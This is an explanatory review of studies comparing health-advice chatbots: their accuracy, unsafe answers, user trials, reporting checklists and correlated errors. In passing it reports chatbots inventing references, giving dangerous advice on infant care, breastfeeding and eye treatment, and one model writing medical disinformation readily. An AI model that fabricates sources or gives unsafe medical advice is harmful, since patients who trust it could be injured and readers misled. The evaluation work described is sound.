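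Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in *Comparing the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash*, which tested the models on questions about the immune disease lupus. The differences were small, and Gemini was the newest of the three models.

*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on nerve pain caused by diabetes. ChatGPT generally scored highest for content, but the researchers detected no difference in safety between the chatbots, and all five gave some unsafe or potentially unsafe advice.

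Versions from the same developer can also perform very differently. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* tested chatbots on 200 multiple-choice questions about diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-5 scored highest, followed closely by DeepSeek-V3.2, while the older ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the weaker group with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, a study of information about appendicitis, the older Claude-2 scored 51.3 out of 80 on a version of DISCERN, while two versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard scored between 60.7 and 62.3.

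Which chatbot scores highest also often depends on the scale. *The readability and quality paradox* reports that, on child health questions, Grok-4 had the highest DISCERN scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest scores for overall quality, and DeepSeek the most readable answers. *A comparative analysis of readability, quality, and reliability* attributes Perplexity's high DISCERN scores on resuscitation advice to its many sources.

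*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were invented. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A scale that counts references without checking that they exist could therefore rank Claude last, because it would give the other two models credit for invented references.

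### The 2026 review of health communication

In *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies of language models in communication between patients, clinicians and the public. They left out studies that only tested whether a model answered fixed questions correctly. ChatGPT appeared in 83 of the 96 studies, and just 19 compared how different models performed.

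Those 19 don't produce one ranking either. ChatGPT was more accurate than Bard in several tasks, including advice on dental implants and explanations of pathology reports. It did slightly worse than Claude when giving advice on nose surgery. ChatGPT and two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, did about equally well on pregnancy care. In conversations about mental health, users found a chatbot called Pi more empathetic than ChatGPT.

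Chang and colleagues also conclude that DeepSeek's answers were clearer and more readable than those of ChatGPT and Gemini, but the later study of nerve pain found that DeepSeek generally used more difficult language. Chang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they included, so their review is more reliable as a record of what researchers have tried than as evidence of which chatbot is best.

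### Sixteen doctors' worth of questions, four chatbots

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. They collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The questions were split about equally among general adult medicine, children's health and women's health.

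Between September and December 2024, the team typed each question into four public chatbots without further instructions. A physician then judged whether each answer was as good as a specialist's written reply. The physician labeled any answer that fell short "problematic", and also "unsafe" if following it could harm the patient. Physicians did not know which chatbot they were rating.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers | Average rating out of 5 |
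|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

The paper shows Gemini's unsafe rate only in a chart, but the reported test statistics match 17 unsafe answers out of 222, or 7.7%. Fifteen of the Llama answers came from Llama 3.0 because Meta changed the model on its website while the team was collecting answers.

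Some of the errors could have been fatal. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested giving a baby water or diluted juice, although water is dangerous for babies under six months. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast. Llama recommended putting diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eyes.

Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so the percentages are uncertain. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician rated all four answers.

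For problematic answers, Draelos and colleagues found significant differences only between Llama and both Claude and Gemini. But their test treated the four sets of answers as unrelated, even though the chatbots had answered the same questions. The ratings of any two chatbots correlated at between 0.26 and 0.38. Allowing for even the weakest correlation would make the gaps between Claude and GPT-4o, and between GPT-4o and Llama, significant too. The paper therefore probably understates how much the chatbots differed. For unsafe answers, Claude was significantly better than both GPT-4o and Llama even on the original test.

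All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine, including "How do you treat hypothermia?" On the other 133 questions (60%), some chatbots gave an acceptable answer and others did not. A patient's choice of chatbot could therefore matter, at least with these versions, which are now two years old.

The most common problem was that the chatbots nearly always answered at once instead of asking for more information. A question about bleeding in pregnancy, for example, needs a different answer in the first weeks than in the last. The researchers sent only one message per question, so they could not test whether more information would have improved the advice.

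### Audits of consumer chatbots in 2026

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 included two more developers, DeepSeek and xAI. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each on subjects that attract misinformation, such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that Grok had the largest share of answers in the most serious category.

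The audit's overall rate is higher than any chatbot's rate in Draelos and colleagues' study, but the rates are not comparable because the audit used questions written to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, whereas Draelos and colleagues used ordinary searches. The audit is more useful for showing how chatbots respond to a user who already believes something false.

Another kind of audit tests triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, with 16 variations of each. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. The study tested no other chatbot, so it can't show whether others make this error as often.

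*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed this up by testing five leading models on 17 new cases. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time when cases had a structured, exam-like format, and 70.1% when they read like a patient's message. That difference is about as large as the gap between Claude and Gemini in Draelos and colleagues' study. Audits that format their cases differently could therefore give equally good chatbots different scores.

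### What happens when people use the chatbots?

In most of these studies, researchers chose the questions and experts judged the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make better decisions.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the right next step for each from five options: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

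The team first gave each full scenario directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. They collected 600 responses per model for naming a relevant condition and 600 for choosing the next step.

They also randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of the three models or to a control group. Each participant read up to two scenarios, imagined being the patient and answered the same two questions. People in the model groups had to chat with their model at least once and did not know which one it was. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The team collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

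| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model in conversation: mentions a relevant condition | People: average number of relevant conditions listed (95% confidence interval) | Model alone: right next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

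The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when tested alone, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than any of the three groups that used a model, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models made no clear difference to how often people chose the correct next step, which was 43% of the time across all four groups. The reported test results imply that each model group was within about two percentage points of the control group, so the model groups were at most about four points apart. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o had led Llama 3 by 16 points.

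### Why did the differences shrink?

A model's medical knowledge helps only if the user describes the right symptoms, the model mentions the right condition, and the user recognises that it is the right one. Much of this depends on the user, so a better model can't prevent every failure.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. GPT-4o and Llama 3 would have had the same difficulty with that message.

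People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than at random.

A rough calculation shows how these losses reduce a model's lead. Suppose one model knows the condition in 99% of cases and another in 91%. With either model, 70% of that knowledge comes up in conversation, and people put half of what comes up into their answers:

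0.99 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 35%

0.91 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 32%

An eight-point lead has become a three-point one, too small to detect reliably with 600 responses per group.

The losses differed between models. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone but most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions. A model may often mention the right condition without making it stand out to users.

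Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Such variation within one model makes differences between models harder to detect.

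Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take advice more seriously. The researchers also accessed the models through APIs, without the instructions and memory that an app adds. But these limitations applied to all three models, so they are unlikely to explain why the models' users had such similar results.

### Can other tests predict this?

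A model's score on exam questions did not predict how well people did when they used it. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real participants performed. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right next step in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. How difficult a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how difficult it was for people when choosing a next step, and unrelated when naming conditions. This is a reason for caution about rankings from simulated consultations, such as those Fang and colleagues used to compare 31 models.

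*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first vague worry and the organised case that a benchmark supplies. Most tests leave this gap out. A model can do well on the organised case and still miss a warning sign that the patient never thought to mention.

Newer models may ask better questions, but a better model may not be enough on its own. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, even physicians using the much newer GPT-5.4 sent few messages and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

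Changing how a chatbot runs the conversation may help more. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in Google's health app, offered to 5,960 adults in the US. The trial compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions designed to guide people through the steps of preparing for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and rated safety similarly high across versions. Participants who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

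The trial compared designs rather than developers, and had no group without a chatbot. It also measured how prepared people felt, whereas Bean and colleagues checked whether people chose the right care. It therefore can't show whether patients using today's chatbots would make better decisions than those using a search engine.

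## What do published comparisons leave out?

Many published comparisons leave out details that readers need to identify the models, repeat the test or judge the scores, such as the exact model version, the date of the test or how the researchers decided that an answer was correct. Two checklists from 2025 set out what authors should report. Reviews published in 2026 still found large gaps in reporting, although many of the studies they covered came out too early to have used either checklist.

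### The review of 137 studies

Huo and colleagues searched three databases on 27 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. They selected 137 studies of chatbot health advice from 7,752 articles. The most common subject was treatment, which 91 of the studies covered.

ChatGPT appeared in 135 of the 137 studies, Google's Bard in 11 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in eight. Only 16 teams explained why they had chosen a particular chatbot. The review's text gives ChatGPT's share as 99.3%, but the correct figure is 98.5%, as in its table. The authors may have copied the wrong figure from the share of studies that tested proprietary models, which was 136 out of 137. Some other counts contain similar errors, such as the studies with and without a prompt-testing phase, which add up to 139. None of these errors is large enough to change the findings.

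By Huo and colleagues' standard, only one study fully described the version it tested. According to a footnote, 59 of the ChatGPT studies reported whether they had used "3.5" or "4", and the other 76 did not report even that. The number doesn't identify the exact model, because OpenAI had updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then. Chen, Hu and colleagues' 12-dataset benchmark, for example, used the June 2023 versions. The number also doesn't show whether a team used the app or the API, so two teams could both write "GPT-4" and have tested different systems.

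### What the missing details hide

The table shows how many of the 137 studies reported each detail, and what a reader can't do when it is missing. Huo and colleagues did not count how many studies reported whether they used the app or the API.

| Detail | Studies that reported it | What a reader can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 1 | Match the result to a particular model |
| Date of the questions | 54 | Work out which model the app was probably running |
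| Temperature | 2 | Repeat the test with the same amount of randomness |
| Full prompts | 93 | Put the same questions to another model |
| Number of queries | 48 | Tell a typical answer from the best of several |
| App or API | Not counted | Know whether hidden instructions, search or memory could have affected the answers |
| Guideline used as the reference standard | 21 | Check the "correct" answers against a published source |
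| Raters unaware of which chatbot wrote the answer | 16 | Rule out favouritism towards a well-known chatbot |

The number of attempts can create a difference between two equally good chatbots. Suppose each gives a safe answer to a question 60% of the time. A researcher asks Gemini once, but asks ChatGPT three times and keeps the best answer. The chance of recording a safe answer from ChatGPT is then

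1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

ChatGPT would appear to be safe 94% of the time and Gemini 60%. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell why. Repeated answers can vary a lot in practice. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise cancer teams, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the question. In another study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies may have used different settings, so they don't show that Claude is more consistent than ChatGPT.

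Starting a new chat for each question can also change the answers. If a question about ibuprofen follows a patient's question about warfarin in the same chat, the chatbot may warn that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. A new chat wouldn't include the warfarin question. Only 32 of the 137 studies reported the number of prompts or chat windows.

The reference standard is the largest problem when comparing scores across studies. In 89 studies (65%), the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion, without citing a source. If one team believes that a patient with an INR of 6.2 and bleeding gums needs vitamin K, and another believes that stopping warfarin is enough, the same chatbot answer could earn full marks from one team and fail with the other. If each team named the guideline it used, readers could at least see why the scores differed.

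Knowing which chatbot wrote an answer can also influence a rater's judgment. None of the 137 studies reported showing the answers to raters in random order, and 40 did not report how many raters they used.

### What CHART asks authors to report

After the review, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, published the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART. In two rounds of voting, 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others rated possible items. A panel of 48 then settled on 12 items with 39 subitems. These are the ones that matter most for comparing models:

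- Model (items 3 and 4): the name and version of both the chatbot and the model inside it, the date of release or last update, whether they are open-source or proprietary, and whether anyone has modified the model.
- Prompts (item 5): where the questions came from, who wrote and tested them, and their full text.
- Queries (item 6): the route of access, the day and place, whether each prompt had its own chat, and every answer.
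- Evaluation (item 7): the reference standard, the scoring process, the number and background of the raters, and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating.
- Sample and results (items 8 to 10): how the researchers chose the number of questions, any test of whether answers were repeatable, what was wrong with each incorrect answer, and any harmful responses.

A companion paper, the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), gives the reasons for each subitem. Authors should name the chatbot and the model separately because the chatbot's software can also affect the answers. Where possible, they should give a dated label such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because developers may update a model without announcing the change or renaming the model. Location matters because medical recommendations differ between countries, and the available models can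 differ too.

The CHART checklist is weaker on settings. Researchers need to report a model's parameters only if the model is new or they have modified it, and changing the temperature counts as a modification. A team that uses the default settings can therefore complete the checklist without reporting the temperature.

The companion paper's sample entries show how easily authors can confuse the app with the API. In an invented study, the researchers use gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with a temperature of 0.8 through ChatGPT's web page, where ordinary users can't set the temperature. *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, which tested four chatbots through their apps, reports that its authors couldn't change such settings. A reader of the sample entry couldn't tell whether the researchers had used the API or copied the settings from OpenAI's documentation. The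 CHART Collaborative does warn that the entries illustrate the checklist and are not examples of good methods.

### What TRIPOD-LLM adds

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, including extraction, summarising and translation. Its checklist has 19 items and 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study.

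The subitem on how the model generated its text is the most useful addition for comparing models. Under it, authors who evaluate a model report the temperature, the maximum output length, any repetition penalties and the seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), even if they kept the defaults. Output length alone can reverse a ranking, as it did in Han and colleagues' study of Japanese case reports.

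TRIPOD-LLM also has authors report when the model's training ended, along with the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop and test it. These dates help readers judge the risk of contamination. Other subitems cover the raters' instructions, how often they agreed, the computing power used and whether the code is available. When a developer has not published a detail, authors can state that it is unavailable.

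Neither checklist includes reasoning effort or web search by name, although both can change a model's answers. Authors can report them with the other settings, but a checklist written before these features became common won't prompt them to. Choosing a checklist is also getting harder, since another one, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, was published in February 2026.

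### Do authors comply?

The most direct evidence comes from *Reporting Completeness of Clinical Trials Evaluating Large Language Model Interventions in Medicine* (September 2026), in which Chen, Blayne and colleagues checked 68 trial reports against several checklists. On average, the reports met 52% of the requirements in CHART, 40% in TRIPOD-LLM and 46% in CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials. They usually described the background and possible benefits, but were much less consistent about the model's version, settings and how it was accessed. Most of the reports came out in 2024 and 2025, and CHART appeared only in August 2025, so the 52% is better read as a baseline than as a measure of compliance.

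In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. They compared those published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online.

| Detail reported | All 246 studies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
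| Whether the study used an API | 25.2% | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

In one place, the paper's text gives 13.8% for the last row, but 16.7% matches the counts in its table. Only the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It fell partly because more papers included examples of their prompts instead of the full set. The comparison is weak evidence of whether TRIPOD-LLM works, because many of the later papers must have been finished, or nearly so, before it appeared.

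These figures look much worse than Bin Tareaf and colleagues' rates of 38.4% for 2023 and 73.5% for 2026, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues accepted any one identifying detail, whereas Suh and colleagues checked for each detail separately and required the exact version. Authors may well be naming models more often while still leaving out most of what a reader needs to repeat the test.

Smaller reviews from 2026 found different gaps. In the tumour board review, 23 of 31 studies described their prompts in enough detail to reproduce them, but only three fully reported the model's settings. The review suggests that unreported settings may explain some of the differences in performance between studies. Of the 31 studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 24 had no blinding, and most of the 31 asked each question only once. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based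 Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* provided its full prompts, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models.

Exam studies seem to do better, perhaps because an answer key provides the reference standard and removes the need for raters. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* rated 10 of 14 studies as high quality and none as low. Five of the 14 still did not report how they had prompted the model.

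### Rewriting "we asked ChatGPT and Gemini 20 questions"

That sentence leaves out nearly everything in the table of missing details. Here is how an adequate version might read for an invented study of advice about warfarin:

> We tested the free web versions of two proprietary chatbots, ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google), in Leeds, UK, on 14 and 15 April 2026. The sites listed the models as "GPT-5.3 Instant" and "Gemini 3 Flash Fast" but did not show a dated version, the temperature or the hidden instructions. We turned memory off, left web search on its default setting and noted which answers cited web pages. The 20 questions came from calls to a hospital's warfarin clinic, and a former patient helped us put them into everyday English. We asked each chatbot each question three times, in random order, starting a new chat every time and adding no instructions. We kept all 120 answers. Before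 we collected them, two haematologists used the national guideline (cited in full) to list what a correct answer to each question should contain and what would make it unsafe. We removed the chatbots' names and formatting from the answers, and two pharmacists then separately scored each one for correctness and safety. A third settled disagreements, and we report how often the first two agreed. We averaged the three scores for each question before comparing the chatbots across the 20 questions. We chose 20 because the raters had limited time, so the study could detect only a large difference. The appendix contains every question, answer, scoring list and score.

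If the researchers had used the API, they would replace the model names with dated identifiers where developers provide them. They would also report the temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and any system prompt they had written, and share their code.

The first paragraph of the example also states what the researchers could not find out. The CHART Collaborative recommends this for proprietary models, saying that authors should report as much as they can and acknowledge what they can't as a limitation.

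### The study that couldn't name its model

Sometimes even the model's name is unavailable. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of the Medical Library Association*) followed CHART. It compared five chatbots' answers to 45 clinical questions with evidence summaries by the team's own information scientists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of the 225 answers, 20.9% matched the summaries completely and 78.7% partially. The chatbots did not differ significantly (p = 0.46).

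The study's completed checklist, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, lists ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3 and "Copilot (version not specified)". Microsoft's website did not show which model was answering. Copilot also chooses a model automatically based on what the user types, so even if Microsoft had named one, that model might not have produced all 45 answers.

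Copilot can use OpenAI's GPT models, as ChatGPT does. Blasingame and colleagues treated the two as independent because Microsoft integrates and selects the models in its own way. That is reasonable for comparing products, but a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT and Copilot performed similarly because the same model generated some of the answers for both.

The other model names are incomplete too. "ChatGPT-4o" covers several updates to the model, and the team collected answers from 24 January to 24 April 2025. The checklist gives one date range for all five chatbots, but xAI did not release Grok-3 until February, so it can't have answered every question on the same day as the others. A date for each answer would let readers check whether a model was updated partway through.

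Authors can be clear about what they tested even when a company doesn't disclose its model. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which studied advice on vegetarian and vegan diets and also followed CHART, explains that it compared chatbot products under recorded settings, not the underlying models alone. "Copilot's website in early 2025" is therefore an adequate label for the product, although nobody could use it to repeat the test today.

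### Better reporting or better studies?

Researchers can report a weak study completely, so a completed checklist does not make a comparison stronger. Blasingame and colleagues are open about their study's limits, and the checklist records them. They did not test whether the chatbots would give the same answers again. The raters knew which chatbot they were rating, and one rater in each pair had written the summary used for comparison. The team also had no reference standard, because clinical experts had not checked the summaries.

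*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots. It leaves repeated answers, random or simultaneous questioning, and blinded ratings to future studies. Huo, Collins and colleagues describe CHART as a guideline for reporting, not a tool for judging a study's quality, though they hope it will indirectly lead to more rigorous research.

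*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that many journals now require reporting checklists, and that these can also guide a study's design. A team that knows it will have to report whether the raters were blinded has a reason to blind them. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a study of Chinese patients' questions about vision loss, was designed from the outset to record model identifiers, access routes and dates, as CHART recommends. In the warfarin example, too, researchers make most of the important choices before they ask the first question, and if they asked everything once, in one long chat, they couldn't fix that by writing a better methods section.

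The strength of this reply depends on when authors first use the checklist. Huo, Collins and colleagues suggest using CHART early in the writing, when the team may already have collected the chatbots' answers. If so, the checklist can reveal a weak design but not fix it. That still helps readers, who can give less weight to ratings they know were unblinded.

Experience with CONSORT suggests that reporting can improve. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports and found that reporting had improved steadily since CONSORT's introduction but was still incomplete. Other changes in medical publishing may have contributed. The analysis measured only whether authors had reported each item, so it can't show whether the trials got better.

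## Does a finding about one chatbot hold for another?

Chatbots from different developers share many weaknesses, and a method that improves one model's answers often improves others. Scores and rankings are much less likely to carry over. Even within one model family, a newer version can be worse at part of a task than the version it replaced.

### What the inference assumes

A paper that tests only ChatGPT and draws conclusions about "large language models" relies on an inference that authors rarely spell out:

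> Chatbot A showed result R on task T, so chatbot B will show R on T.

Suppose researchers send ChatGPT 100 questions from patients who take warfarin, and in 70 cases it gives advice without asking about new medicines. A doctor whose patients use Gemini wants to know whether the finding applies to them. It does if Gemini shares whatever caused ChatGPT's result. Five similarities between chatbots matter most, and any of them may be absent.

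- Ability. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of them correctly. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the same developer, diagnosed 78.6%.
- Training for behaviour. Two equally able models can differ in how readily they refuse a request. In the ten-hospital study, DeepSeek-R1 and the Copilot model tied on diagnosis, but R1 wrote medical disinformation more readily.
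- Settings. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 wrote longer answers in the ChatGPT app than through the API.
- Language. Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, found that Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small scored almost the same on medical questions in English. In Arabic, Mistral led by eight points.
- Users. In Bean and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 at choosing the next step disappeared when members of the public used the models.

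Few findings depend on all five. An exam score doesn't depend on how patients phrase their worries, and a test of English hospital notes doesn't measure performance in Arabic. The warfarin result depends mostly on trained behaviour, since a chatbot may contain information about drug interactions and still not check for them.

Whether a finding about one chatbot holds for another also depends on how precise the claim is. The two chatbots would have to be almost identical in the relevant respects to justify predicting that Gemini will fail to ask for more information in 70 of 100 cases. They can differ much more if the claim is only that Gemini will often fail to ask. Draelos and colleagues' study supports this weaker claim, because all four chatbots it tested nearly always answered without asking for more information.

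### Why models make some of the same mistakes

Some findings are likely to carry over from one chatbot to another because developers use the same basic design, much of the same public training text and similar methods to make their models follow instructions. Some developers also train on answers that another company's model generated, as the makers of several medical models did with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Mistakes in those answers can pass to the new model.

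Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among each question's three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, agreement averaged 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

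The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, not to all the mistakes either one made. In an invented test of 100 questions, A and B each make 20 mistakes, ten of them on the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those ten, B repeats six of A's 20 mistakes, so a particular mistake made by A has a 30% chance of being made by B.

In the same numbers, A and B agree on 76 answers, 70 right and six wrong, so about 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, that figure would be about 2%. A patient who checks ChatGPT's advice with Gemini therefore gains some protection, but less than two independent opinions would give.

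Kim and colleagues then looked for what made some pairs more alike. Models from the same company agreed more often on their shared mistakes, and so did models of the same design or similar size. Accuracy had a larger effect on the smaller leaderboard. According to the team's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of shared mistakes. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be

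0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74

Sharing a developer would add only 0.02. A comparison of four developers' leading chatbots may therefore include less variety than it appears to.

Models with different names can also be closely related. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

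Part of the overlap in models' mistakes may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. Medical tests have this problem too. Many of the questions that every model missed in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study seem to have had faulty answer keys.

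Kim and colleagues' questions covered general academic subjects. For advice to patients, Draelos and colleagues' results allow a rough check. If problems had struck their four chatbots independently, the expected number of questions on which all four gave problematic answers would have been

222 × 0.216 × 0.275 × 0.315 × 0.432 ≈ 2

The actual number was nine. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions, compared with an expected 49. The chatbots tended to succeed and fail together, but this may partly reflect the raters, since one physician judged all four answers to each question and some physicians are stricter than others. The chatbots still split on most of the questions.

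Different models can share a type of weakness without making the same individual mistakes. Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tested several leading models on successive stages of clinical reasoning. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models accurately named the final diagnosis but were worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before settling on one. A doctor using a model outside the study has reason to watch for this weakness, but can't assume that the model fails at the same rate.

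### A procedure that helped many models

The strongest medical evidence that findings carry over between models concerns a procedure rather than a model. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a set of instructions and software that can run on different language models. Nori and colleagues developed it mainly with GPT-4.1, then tried it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

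Each of the 304 journal cases became a simulated consultation. The model being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient. It can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the first asks for it. A third compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and other software adds up the price of the tests.

In the basic version of the test, the model gets a short prompt with instructions to ask questions and order diagnostic tests. With MAI-DxO, the same model plays five doctors who discuss what to do next. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks for inconsistencies.

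In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the short prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. With MAI-DxO, it considered poisoning in the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models. The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models. o3's accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but its average cost per case fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy, probably because the procedure made them consider alternatives that o3 already considered without it.

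MAI-DxO improved accuracy in other model families as it had with GPT-4.1, but the size of the gain varied. With o3, the gain was smaller than the average, though MAI-DxO also lowered the cost.

This is a better test of the inference than most, because each model was compared with itself, with and without MAI-DxO. OpenAI models ran the simulation and judged the diagnoses, but they did so in both conditions, so any bias toward OpenAI's models should largely cancel out. The choice of cases is a more serious limit, because all were rare or confusing enough for a teaching series and none of the patients was healthy. The procedure might help every model on such cases but also lead every model to order unnecessary tests for a patient with a cold.

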